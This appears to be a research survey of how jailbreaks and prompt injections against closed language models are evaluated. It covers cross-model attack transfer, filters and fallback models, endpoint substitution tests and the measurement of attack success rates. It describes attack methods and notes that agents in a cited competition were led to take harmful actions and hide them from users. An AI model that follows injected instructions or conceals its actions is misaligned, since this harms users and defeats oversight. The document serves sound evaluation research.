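Attacks often transfer more readily from one model to another than in reverse, even though similarity between two models is the same in both directions. The clearest evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants placed prompt injections in emails, web pages and code files. To win, they usually had to make the AI agent that read the injection take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

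The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5 or Grok 4 fell in between, succeeding more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

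Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. But part of the asymmetry between strong-to-weak and weak-to-strong transfer follows simply from the models' different attack success rates (ASRs). Suppose people try the same 10,000 attacks on two models, and 850 beat the weak model, 50 beat the strong one and 40 beat both. Then 80% of the attacks that beat the strong model (40 of 50) also beat the weak one, while only 4.7% of those that beat the weak model (40 of 850) also beat the strong one. The ratio of the two transfer rates always equals the ratio of the two ASRs, here 17 to 1, so attacks transfer more often from the harder-to-beat model to the easier one than in the other direction, whatever weaknesses they exploit.

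The rate at which attacks transfer from the strong model to the weak one is more informative than the asymmetry between the two directions. If success on one model were independent of success on the other, only 8.5% of the attacks that beat the strong model would also beat the weak one. The actual rates are 44% to 81%, so success on one is clearly related to success on the other.

The common factor may be a shared weakness in the models or something about the scenarios. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and these may be the ones in which any model is easiest to beat. Comparing results within each scenario would help separate the two explanations. Participants also reused attacks that had worked. Someone could develop an attack on a weak model and adapt it to beat Opus 4.5, and the results would list Opus as the source. Dziemian and colleagues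 warn that this may inflate the transfer rates.

Many attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on the model they had originally beaten. Replayed attacks succeeded at least half the time on Claude and GPT models, about as often as on some of the weaker models. These replay rates give a useful ceiling for transfer rates. If an attack works only 50% of the time on its source model, a 45% success rate on another model means almost nothing was lost in transfer.

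The repeat rate also affects the overall figures. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these, or about a third, came from the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, since those worked again at least half the time. The attack success rate would have been even lower if the attacks had come only from other models.

### Why studies report such different rates

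In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) report far more transfer from an open model to closed ones than Meade and colleagues found among open models. They used an automated search on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to build attacks that are conversations in ordinary language. They then sent the 40 attacks that had received the highest harm score on that model, unchanged, to five closed models. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5, meaning a nearly complete harmful answer.

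| Target | ASR | Replies with the highest score | Complete refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| gpt-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| gemini-3-flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

With only 40 attacks, the percentages are rough. A result of 28 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 82%, and 7 out of 40 with a rate of about 9% to 32%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance does not explain the gap between the two Claude models and the rest. The judge is a bigger concern, because it was gpt-oss-120B, the model on which the researchers had built the attacks. They used its scores both to choose the 40 attacks and to rate the closed models' replies. If it tends to overrate a certain kind of reply, it may have done so both times.

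Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, found much less transfer in a preliminary test on one closed model. Their program tries 70 known jailbreaks on a model and learns which ones to favour, so it carries over a set of preferences among existing attacks rather than a new text. After learning on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, it had an ASR of 21% on xAI's Grok. The rate varied considerably with the model's settings and even with the time of day.

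Even Grok's 21% may overstate what the jailbreaks achieved, because it is a plain attack success rate (ASR), not a gain over the rate without a jailbreak. Requests from the same test set succeeded 44% of the time on average against 15 open models without any jailbreak.

Studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of attack. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 13 kinds of attack on four source models and tried them on three open targets. The average attack success rate on the targets ranged from 3.7% for requests written in cipher to 43.4% for an attack that uses token probabilities to tune its wording. Attacks based on persuasion reached 35.8%, and those that disguise the request as a harmless task, such as writing code, reached up to 32.3%. Xu and colleagues argue that these disguised requests transfer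 well because they exploit tendencies that most language models share. A cipher presumably works only on a model that can read it.

Transfer to GPT-5 can depend heavily on the kind of attack. The GCG texts in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* had an ASR below 2% on it, compared with 70% for the conversations built on gpt-oss-120B. The two studies also differ in their tasks, judges and source models, so the kind of attack probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the low ASR of the GCG texts did not show that GPT-5 would resist the conversations.

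A harder source model filters out weak attacks, as in the competition, and one related to the target is more likely to share its weaknesses. Both effects seem to be present in the results of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, who also replayed attacks among their four open models. Conversations built on gpt-oss-120B worked 72% of the time on its smaller relative, gpt-oss-20B. Those built on Llama 3.1 70B worked only 8% of the time on gpt-oss-20B but 92% of the time on Qwen3-8B. Being related may also have helped the gpt-oss-120B attacks work on gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5, since OpenAI made all three, but it cannot explain the equally high rate on Google's gemini-3-flash.

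Attacks developed on a cautious source model can succeed more often on the target than on the source. Xu and colleagues report a transfer ratio, which is an attack's success rate on the target divided by its success rate on the source. The average ratio was above 1 for three of their 13 attacks, and for one of these it was 2.62. The ratio can exceed 1 because it includes prompts that failed on the source. If 10 of 100 prompts work on a cautious source and 26 of the same 100 work on a laxer target, the ratio is 2.6, but the attack is still weak. A high ratio therefore reflects the difference between the two models more than the danger of the attack.

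The age of the target has some influence too. Xu and colleagues also ran their 13 attacks directly on ten models. The average attack success rate was 59% on GPT-3.5, but only 17% on OpenAI's later o1-mini and 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They describe a large gap between older and newer models, but their results include clear exceptions, such as Qwen3-235B, which came out in 2025 and averaged 62%. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's release date.

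These direct tests also show that an attack can have the best average transfer rate in the study and still be nearly useless against particular closed models. The top attack averaged 43.4% across three transfer targets, all of them open models. When the researchers ran it directly on closed models, it never worked on o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it worked only 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

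Even a comparison of two generations of one developer's models needs care. When the attacks were replayed after the competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed some of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. The newer model may well be more robust, but this difference also favored it in the comparison.

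### Attacks through images

Many language models also accept images, and a tester can use gradients to alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request. This is much easier than searching for a suffix. Given the results on image classifiers, one might also expect these images to transfer well to other models.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found the opposite in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which covered more than 40 open models. Their images reliably jailbroke the models used to build them, called surrogates, but had little or no effect on other models, even when the researchers used several surrogates at once. Partial transfer appeared only between near-identical models, such as two versions saved at different points in the same training run. Using larger groups of very similar surrogates did improve transfer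 to a specific target.

This fits the idea that attacks transfer better between similar models, but for this kind of attack the models have to be very similar. It also shows that an attack can work well on its source model and still fail to transfer. One possible reason is that an easy search can succeed by exploiting peculiarities of the source model alone. A conversation that has to make sense as text is less able to rely on them. The failure concerns only one family of gradient-based methods, so images built in another way might still transfer.

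### What a failed transfer shows

When a judge correctly finds that a transfer attack succeeded, the deployed system has a weakness, no matter which model the tester used to build the attack.

A failure to carry over is much harder to interpret. The target may be robust, the attack may have been weak, the surrogate may have been a poor match, or the provider may have blocked this particular attack. Meade and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis because they could not know whether OpenAI had already patched its models against GCG suffixes, or what filters and system prompts surrounded them.

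Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran both transfer and direct attacks on the same open models, so their experiments show how misleading a poor surrogate can be. The table gives the percentage of attacks that worked after transfer, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests for which a search on the target itself found a working attack.

| Attacks built on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
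|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |
| The target itself, up to 100 attempts per request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Suppose gpt-oss-120B were a closed model and a tester had only Llama 3.1 70B for developing attacks. The tester would measure an attack success rate of 6% and might well call the model robust, although a direct search succeeds on 90% of requests. The direct search had up to 100 attempts per request, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it reached 40% within ten attempts, still well above the best transfer result of 24%.

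We can use the same figures to calculate how much evidence of robustness one failed attack provides. Suppose attacks from a given surrogate work 6% of the time on a vulnerable model and never on a robust one. By Kaur's measure, a single failure then provides |log₂(0.94)|, or 0.09 bits. If the attacks work 72% of the time on a vulnerable model, as those from gpt-oss-120B did on gpt-oss-20B, a failure provides |log₂(0.28)|, or 1.84 bits. It would take about 20 independent failures with the weaker surrogate to provide as much evidence as one with the stronger surrogate, and probably more in practice, since attacks from the same search tend to fail together.

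The tester doesn't know these rates in advance for a closed target, but can estimate them by first trying the attacks on other models known to be vulnerable, preferably from different developers. If the attacks fail there too, their failure on the closed model is very little evidence of robustness. If they work on most of those models and fail on the closed one, robustness becomes a more plausible explanation, though a filter or a patch could produce the same result.

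Repeating each attack also helps. If an attack works on its source model half the time, as many in the competition did, a single replay on an equally vulnerable target would still fail half the time, but five replays would all fail only 3% of the time. Replaying every attack once is enough to estimate the average success rate, but not to tell which attacks failed to transfer and which failed by chance.

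A patch is easier to detect with a new attack than with more copies of an old one. If a published attack fails and a new one of the same kind succeeds, the provider has probably patched against the specific text without fixing the underlying weakness. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but had not transferred to any closed model. Choosing these attacks was a sensible precaution because the exact texts pose little immediate danger to the closed models, but someone might still be able to adapt them.

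How much a tester loses by working on a surrogate depends on what the attack has to learn. The program of Shukla and colleagues lost little between related open models. When it learned its preferences on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, its ASR on the 27-billion-parameter version was 87%, two percentage points lower than when it learned on the larger model directly. Learning on Llama 3.3 70B, from a different developer, gave 88%. The program only had to learn which well-known jailbreaks generally work, and these were similar across the models. Finding a new text that works on a particular model is harder, and the gap in the table for that task ranges from 8 to 92 percentage points.

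There is less evidence for closed models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compare the 70% success rate of their transfer attack on GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash with results from Jargon, a concurrent attack that its developers optimised separately for each target. Jargon reportedly succeeded at least 90% of the time on both models. The two attacks use different methods, so the gap of at least 20 points does not isolate the effect of optimising directly on the target. Still, it suggests that even a very successful transfer attack can understate what a direct attack would achieve.

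A low transfer rate is some evidence that a model can withstand attackers who get only one attempt, provided the test used attacks as good as theirs. To claim robustness against attackers who can query the model repeatedly, an evaluator has to attack that model directly.

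## What differs between two API models besides the models themselves?

An evaluator who attacks a closed model through its API is attacking the whole deployed system, not only the model. Suppose a tester makes the same 500 attempts to get each of two systems to name the murderer, and the first does so in 15 replies and the second in 60. The second model may be easier to jailbreak, or the first system may have a better filter, a stricter system prompt or a lower sampling temperature, or another model may have written some of its replies.

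### Safeguards and customer tiers

Two product names can refer to one model. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with different safeguards, and describes both in a single system card from June 2026. A tester who finds that Fable refuses a request and Mythos complies has learned something about the safeguards, even though the test looks like a comparison of two models.

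One model name can also cover several levels of restriction. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Testers with ordinary accounts and testers in the programme could publish different refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra, and both could be correct.

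Filters can even reverse a ranking. If a model complies with a share p of attacks, and a filter stops a share b of the harmful replies, the tester measures an ASR of

p(1 − b)

Suppose one model complies with 20% of attacks, but a filter blocks 90% of its harmful replies, so the system's attack success rate is 2%. Another model complies with 4% of attacks and has no filter, so its attack success rate is 4%. An ordinary customer gets less harmful text from the first system, even though its model complies with attacks five times as often. The ranking reverses if the first provider relaxes its filter enough for a trusted customer.

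### Replies from another model

Some systems pass a request to a second model when the first one's safeguards block it, which Anthropic's documentation calls fallback. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, labelled the leading entry in its September 2026 table "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is a reasoning setting, and "with fallback" means the score may include answers that Opus 5.5 did not write.

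Fallback matters more in safety tests than in most others because harmful requests are the most likely to trigger it. Suppose a classifier stops 60 of 100 harmful requests and passes them to a second model, which complies with six. The first model receives the other 40 and complies with two. A tester who attributes every reply to the first model will report an attack success rate of 8% for it, although the second model wrote six of the eight harmful replies. If the API reports which model answered, the tester can calculate a separate rate for each, but otherwise the 8% describes only the two models combined.

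### Prompts, settings and the software around the model

A system prompt can change a model's replies so much that the model looks like a different one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests which compare text from two services can wrongly indicate that an honest provider has substituted another model, when the provider is only using a different system prompt.

Sampling settings also matter. The temperature controls how strongly the model favours its more probable tokens. At temperature T, a token with original probability p gets a new probability proportional to

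p^(1/T)

Suppose that a model is about to write either a refusal, with probability 90%, or the murderer's name, with probability 10%. At temperature 1 it names the murderer 10% of the time. At 0.6 the figure falls to 2.5%, and at 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, it never does. (If compliance were the more probable option, a lower temperature would make it more frequent.)

Testers can't always run two API models at the same temperature. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ran commercial models at temperature 0 to get nearly repeatable answers, but they had to run Moonshot AI's Kimi-k2.6 at 0.6 because of the provider's restrictions.

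Some variation between runs remains even at low temperatures. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion questions to two versions of GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1, running each version twice. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March 2023 version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed. Comparing this with the repeat runs shows that randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

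The same model can perform very differently depending on how much it reasons before answering. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4's March version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. It was right 59.6% of the time when they asked for a direct answer and 84.0% when they asked it to think step by step. Many current APIs have a setting for reasoning effort, which can produce similar differences without any change to the prompt. Comparing one model at low effort with another at high effort therefore partly measures the effect of the setting.

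The software that runs the test can matter even more. When a model has to act over many steps, a program called a harness passes information to it, carries out its actions and manages which earlier steps stay in its context. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Astra a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparison with other models, but the higher one is still informative because customers can presumably use those features too. A better harness may also help a model get further with a harmful task, so a safety test with a basic harness may underestimate what the system can do.

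### Updates under the same name

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that a provider can update the model behind an API name without changing the name. A tester may therefore be comparing two versions of a model without knowing it.

The system behind GPT-5's API may have changed within two months of the model's release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbots behave in long conversations, including how often they flatter users or push back. The researchers tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those the creators of the Spiral-Bench benchmark had obtained in August. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but by October positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor. GPT-4o, an older model, had about the same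 results both times, so a change in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. The comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI had changed GPT-5's weights or another part of the system.

Chen and colleagues documented an earlier case with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had labeled by date. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions, first plainly and then with a popular jailbreak, and checked by hand whether each reply was a direct answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered.

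| Version | Plain question | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 | 78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8 | 96 |

A claim that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 is the safer model needs a date and a description of the test. On plain questions, GPT-3.5 appeared far more cautious than GPT-4 in March. In June, GPT-4 appeared slightly more cautious, but the difference could be due to chance. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 did better in both months.

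Some apparent changes in a model come from the way testers score it. In the same study, the share of programming problems for which GPT-4's reply ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, contrary to the requested format, and these stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version solved 70%, so the model had become better at the task. A safety judge that searches for a fixed list of refusal phrases can similarly misscore a model when an update changes how it words its refusals. If the judge is itself a closed model, updating it can also change the scores.

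### Is the endpoint serving the model it names?

Customers often reach a model through a company that did not develop it. Cloud providers host open models, and resellers called relays pass requests on to closed ones. Either can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, or by replacing it with a cheaper one. A tester who doesn't notice may attribute the cheaper model's failures to the advertised model.

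Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to check this with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as a private copy of an open model. For any two replies to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

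(average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two endpoint replies) − 2 × (average similarity of one reply from each)

If both sources serve the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two reference replies agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 22, and a reply from each at 15. The distance is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 15, or 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sources many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

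In trials with known alterations, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, using only ten replies to each of 25 prompts. It also detected fine-tuning in more than half of trials after only 42 training steps. Even fine-tuning on computer code changed the models' replies to Wikipedia passages enough for the test to detect it. The test nearly always detected the substitution of a completely different model, but it missed about a quarter of substitutions between some closely related Llama models.

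Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so about 0.3 failures would be expected if every endpoint served those weights. All four Perplexity endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, while all of Microsoft Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.) Some differences were large; Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the replies.

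These endpoints have probably changed since 2024, but the result is still a reason for caution about any safety test that uses a third-party host. A wrongly implemented sampling setting can also change the distribution of replies, so the failures do not show that a host acted dishonestly or that its version was less safe.

A tester without access to a closed model's weights can use the developer's own API as the reference when checking whether a relay offers the same thing. An earlier sample from the same API can reveal an update, but not whether the update made the model safer. Either comparison requires the same prompts and settings on both sides. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 30 cases in which the model was the same but the role prompt, temperature or supporting documents varied, and it raised an alarm in 29. These alarms were false in that nobody had swapped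 the model, but the distribution of replies had changed, which a safety tester may well want to know.

Fang and colleagues designed knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) to ignore such variation. It uses facts on which a model repeats the same answer every time, even if the answer is wrong, but other models often answer differently. These facts fall between common ones, which most models know, and very obscure ones, on which no model answers consistently. For example, a model might always give the same wrong year for a minor battle, which helps identify it.

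The method has three steps. First, the tester has the official API suggest many facts with numerical answers, asks about each one under varied settings and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. Then the tester asks these questions again to measure how often the official model disagrees with its own recorded answers, and calculates a cautious upper bound for this rate, p₀. Finally, the tester puts the questions to the suspect endpoint. If k of its n valid answers disagree with the record, the tester calculates

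P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

which is the chance of at least k disagreements if the endpoint's true rate is p₀. A result below 5% counts as evidence of a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with itself on 4.3% of 681 questions, so by this rule an endpoint sold under its name fails at a disagreement rate of roughly 8%.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions that would save a relay money or otherwise benefit it, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with an unchanged model. Those 16 trials alone could not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but 28 more in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which lowers the bound to about 7%. In the experiment with varied prompts and settings, KBF caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. These are the developers' own results, so an independent comparison would be valuable. One check of GPT-6 Astra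 cost only about $0.67, not counting the first two steps.

On six relay platforms, KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and 28 tests at the 5% level could produce one or two false alarms by chance. Other results are harder to explain that way. One platform's endpoints for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the official answers 47.9% and 43.8% of the time. In Fang and colleagues' tests on four reference models, substituting a different model produced disagreement rates of 21% to 56%. They caution, however, that a flag does not establish its cause.

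Price also made a difference. Seven platforms sold the two Claude models in a cheap and a more expensive tier. KBF flagged the cheap version of Opus on five of them and the expensive version on only one. For Sonnet, the counts were two and one. Anyone running a safety test through the cheapest relay would have run a considerable risk of testing something other than Claude.

A relay can also divert only some of its requests to a substitute model. Suppose the official model disagrees with its record on 4% of questions, the substitute on 44% and the suspect endpoint on 14%. Full substitution would raise disagreement by 40 points, and the endpoint shows a rise of 10, so the relay is probably diverting about a quarter of its requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the diverted share had to reach between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models, for KBF to detect it 95% of the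 time, so KBF would often miss a relay that diverts one request in ten.

A more serious problem for safety testing is that KBF and the two-sample test usually send harmless questions. If a system routes only suspicious requests to another model, the advertised model may answer all the harmless ones. The endpoint then passes the identity test even though a different model answers every jailbreak attempt.

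Newer tests reduce some of these problems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids recognisable query patterns, so a dishonest provider cannot easily spot the test and send it to the genuine model. But it requires a local copy of the genuine model, so outsiders cannot use it to test closed models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by biases in their single-token answers, such as a preference for certain numbers when asked for a random one, and needs only ordinary text replies. *AgentProv* compares models' choices of tools in given situations instead of their text, and it told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

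### Who gets credit for a fix?

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to name the murderer in March but fails in June. The developer may have retrained the model to resist this kind of attack, or only added a filter or put another sentence in the system prompt. Even if the API labels refusals that come from a filter, the model may have changed as well.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) uses the transfer attacks of Zou and colleagues as its example. Some closed models became robust to these attacks soon after they were published, but outsiders could not tell whether the developers had fixed the underlying weakness or merely made these attacks fail. Earlier research on image classifiers gives reason to doubt such fixes. Many published defences seemed to work because they hid information that attackers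 needed, and researchers later broke them with better attacks.

GPT-4's results pose the same problem, because its short, uniform refusals could come from a general change in the model's style just as well as from a safety filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the June version probably had a stronger safety layer, but they had no way to check. They found that its replies to sensitive questions had shrunk from more than 600 characters to about 140, often to a bare apology. But its answers about prime numbers had shrunk even more, from 638 characters to four on average, which a safety filter would not explain.

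The source of a refusal may not matter to a customer who can use only the public API. Real attackers also have to get past the whole system, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that research on isolated models can overlook this. They also cite good results from input and output classifiers, so a filter isn't necessarily a superficial fix. The source matters for predicting whether the refusal will persist in another setting. A filter on the developer's servers won't restrict someone who steals the weights, and it may be absent on another host or for a customer with special access. Retraining changes the weights, so its effect remains when they are copied, although fine-tuning may remove it.

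An outsider can use new attacks to find out whether a fix was narrow or broad, but even a broad fix may be in a filter rather than the model. To find out where it is, someone has to run the model with the filters off, and only the developer can allow that.

### Rules and restrictions for testers

Providers also differ in what they permit, which affects which results exist. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, wanted to test commercial systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They left Anthropic's models untested for similar reasons and chose a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, instead.

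The published record can therefore make GLM look worse than its competitors because researchers were able to finish testing it. Suspending accounts is also a safeguard, since it stops malicious customers too. But an attacker can open new accounts under false names, which a researcher who follows the rules can't do. A study cut off by a suspension after 50 queries is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do with thousands.

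Providers also withdraw features that tests depend on. Lau and colleagues' method for testing whether a model's training data included particular texts relies on prefilling, where the customer writes the beginning of the model's reply. They note that some providers no longer offer this option for newer models. Removing it probably makes a system safer, since attackers can use prefilling to start a reply with agreement. But it also prevents auditors from repeating some of the most successful black-box techniques, including those that Cywiński and colleagues used to uncover secrets. If a method finds a fault in an old model but auditors can't run it on the new one, the lack of a finding isn't evidence that the new model is better.

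An API may offer a feature that doesn't work as the test requires. Lau and colleagues could still prefill replies for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when they gave these models only the beginning of a text, 93% of the replies were in an assistant's voice instead of continuing the text. They concluded that the audit was unreliable for both models. A tester who looked only at the final scores might have mistaken this behavior for a difference in training data.

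Terms of service create a further risk, because they often prohibit the requests that a safety tester has to send. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that these terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research. They asked the major developers for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. To offer either, a company must tell researchers apart from attackers who claim to be researchers, and both send the same prompts. Checking applicants before awarding them a grant should solve this, but the suspension of Limbach and colleagues' account suggests that, at OpenAI at least, such a grant did not yet reliably protect a researcher's account in 2026.

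Schwinn and colleagues propose research APIs that would keep fixed versions of a model available for a guaranteed period. At present, even when a paper reports the exact version tested, others may be unable to repeat the work because nobody outside the company can be sure that version will remain available. With a fixed version, a second team could check a result or try a stronger attack on the same system. The team still could not tell whether the model or a filter had refused, so Schwinn and colleagues also ask companies to share more about their safety systems and training data.

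## When can one closed model be called more robust than another?

A tester can rank two closed models wrongly even when both versions are fixed, their settings are identical and neither has filters around it. Suppose the first model names the murderer in 12% of attacks and the second in 4%. The gap may arise because the tester made more attempts on the first model, the judge misread that model's refusals, or the attacks came from a surrogate that happens to resemble it.

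### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a drug trial to explain what goes wrong when people compare attack success rates (ASRs). Suppose 65% of patients in the trial survive on a new drug, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. A doctor wants to know about future patients, for whom these figures are only estimates. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the two figures would estimate different things, and enrolling more patients would not make them comparable.

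An ASR estimates the probability that an attack achieves its goal:

α = P(s(reply, goal) = 1)

Here s is the success criterion an ideal expert would apply to decide whether a reply is harmful. The goal is drawn at random from a distribution of harmful requests, and the test set is a sample from that distribution. α depends on s, on the distribution, and on the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can work on the target directly.

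Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two ASRs is meaningful if the two values of α are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its α. Running the same test on both models doesn't guarantee either condition. If one developer has trained its model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing for both models. Conversely, a study of toxic speech in Canada needs different test questions in English and French to measure the same concept.

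The paper is a position paper by Microsoft employees, and its experiments use open Llama models. Its argument applies equally to closed ones.

### Fifty attempts against one

If an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

A tester might report this 64% for one model and 20% for another that was attacked only once per goal. The first model would look about three times as vulnerable, even though each attempt on it is only a tenth as likely to succeed.

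Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG had an ASR of 31%, while generation exploitation, which varies the sampling settings, had an ASR of 89%. But generation exploitation used 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful, whereas GCG used only one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time.

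To test how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 replies to each request at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, about 20% of individual replies were harmful at nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a harmful reply in 49 attempts.

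Two models can have the same attack success rate (ASR) on a single attempt but very different ones over repeated attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while a second complies with each request 20% of the time. Both have an ASR of 20% with one attempt per request. With 49 attempts, the first model stays at 20% and the second reaches almost 100%. The two are equally robust against an attacker who gets one attempt per request, but the first is much more robust against a persistent attacker. Anyone ranking the models therefore needs to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

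Repeating a plain request can work about as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. They sampled 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0, and for 83% of the requests, the judge labeled at least one reply harmful. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had an ASR of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. The 83% may also be too high, because the judge had 50 chances per request to label a harmless reply harmful.

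Even the names of the measures are ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers use "Top-1" for two different measures. In one, a goal counts as achieved when any of the tester's prompt templates works. The other is the ASR of the best single template. If a tester has two templates and each works on a different half of the goals, the ASR is 100% by the first measure and 50% by the second.

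### When the judge reverses the order

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. With one attempt per goal, the ASR that a tester should expect to see is

sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

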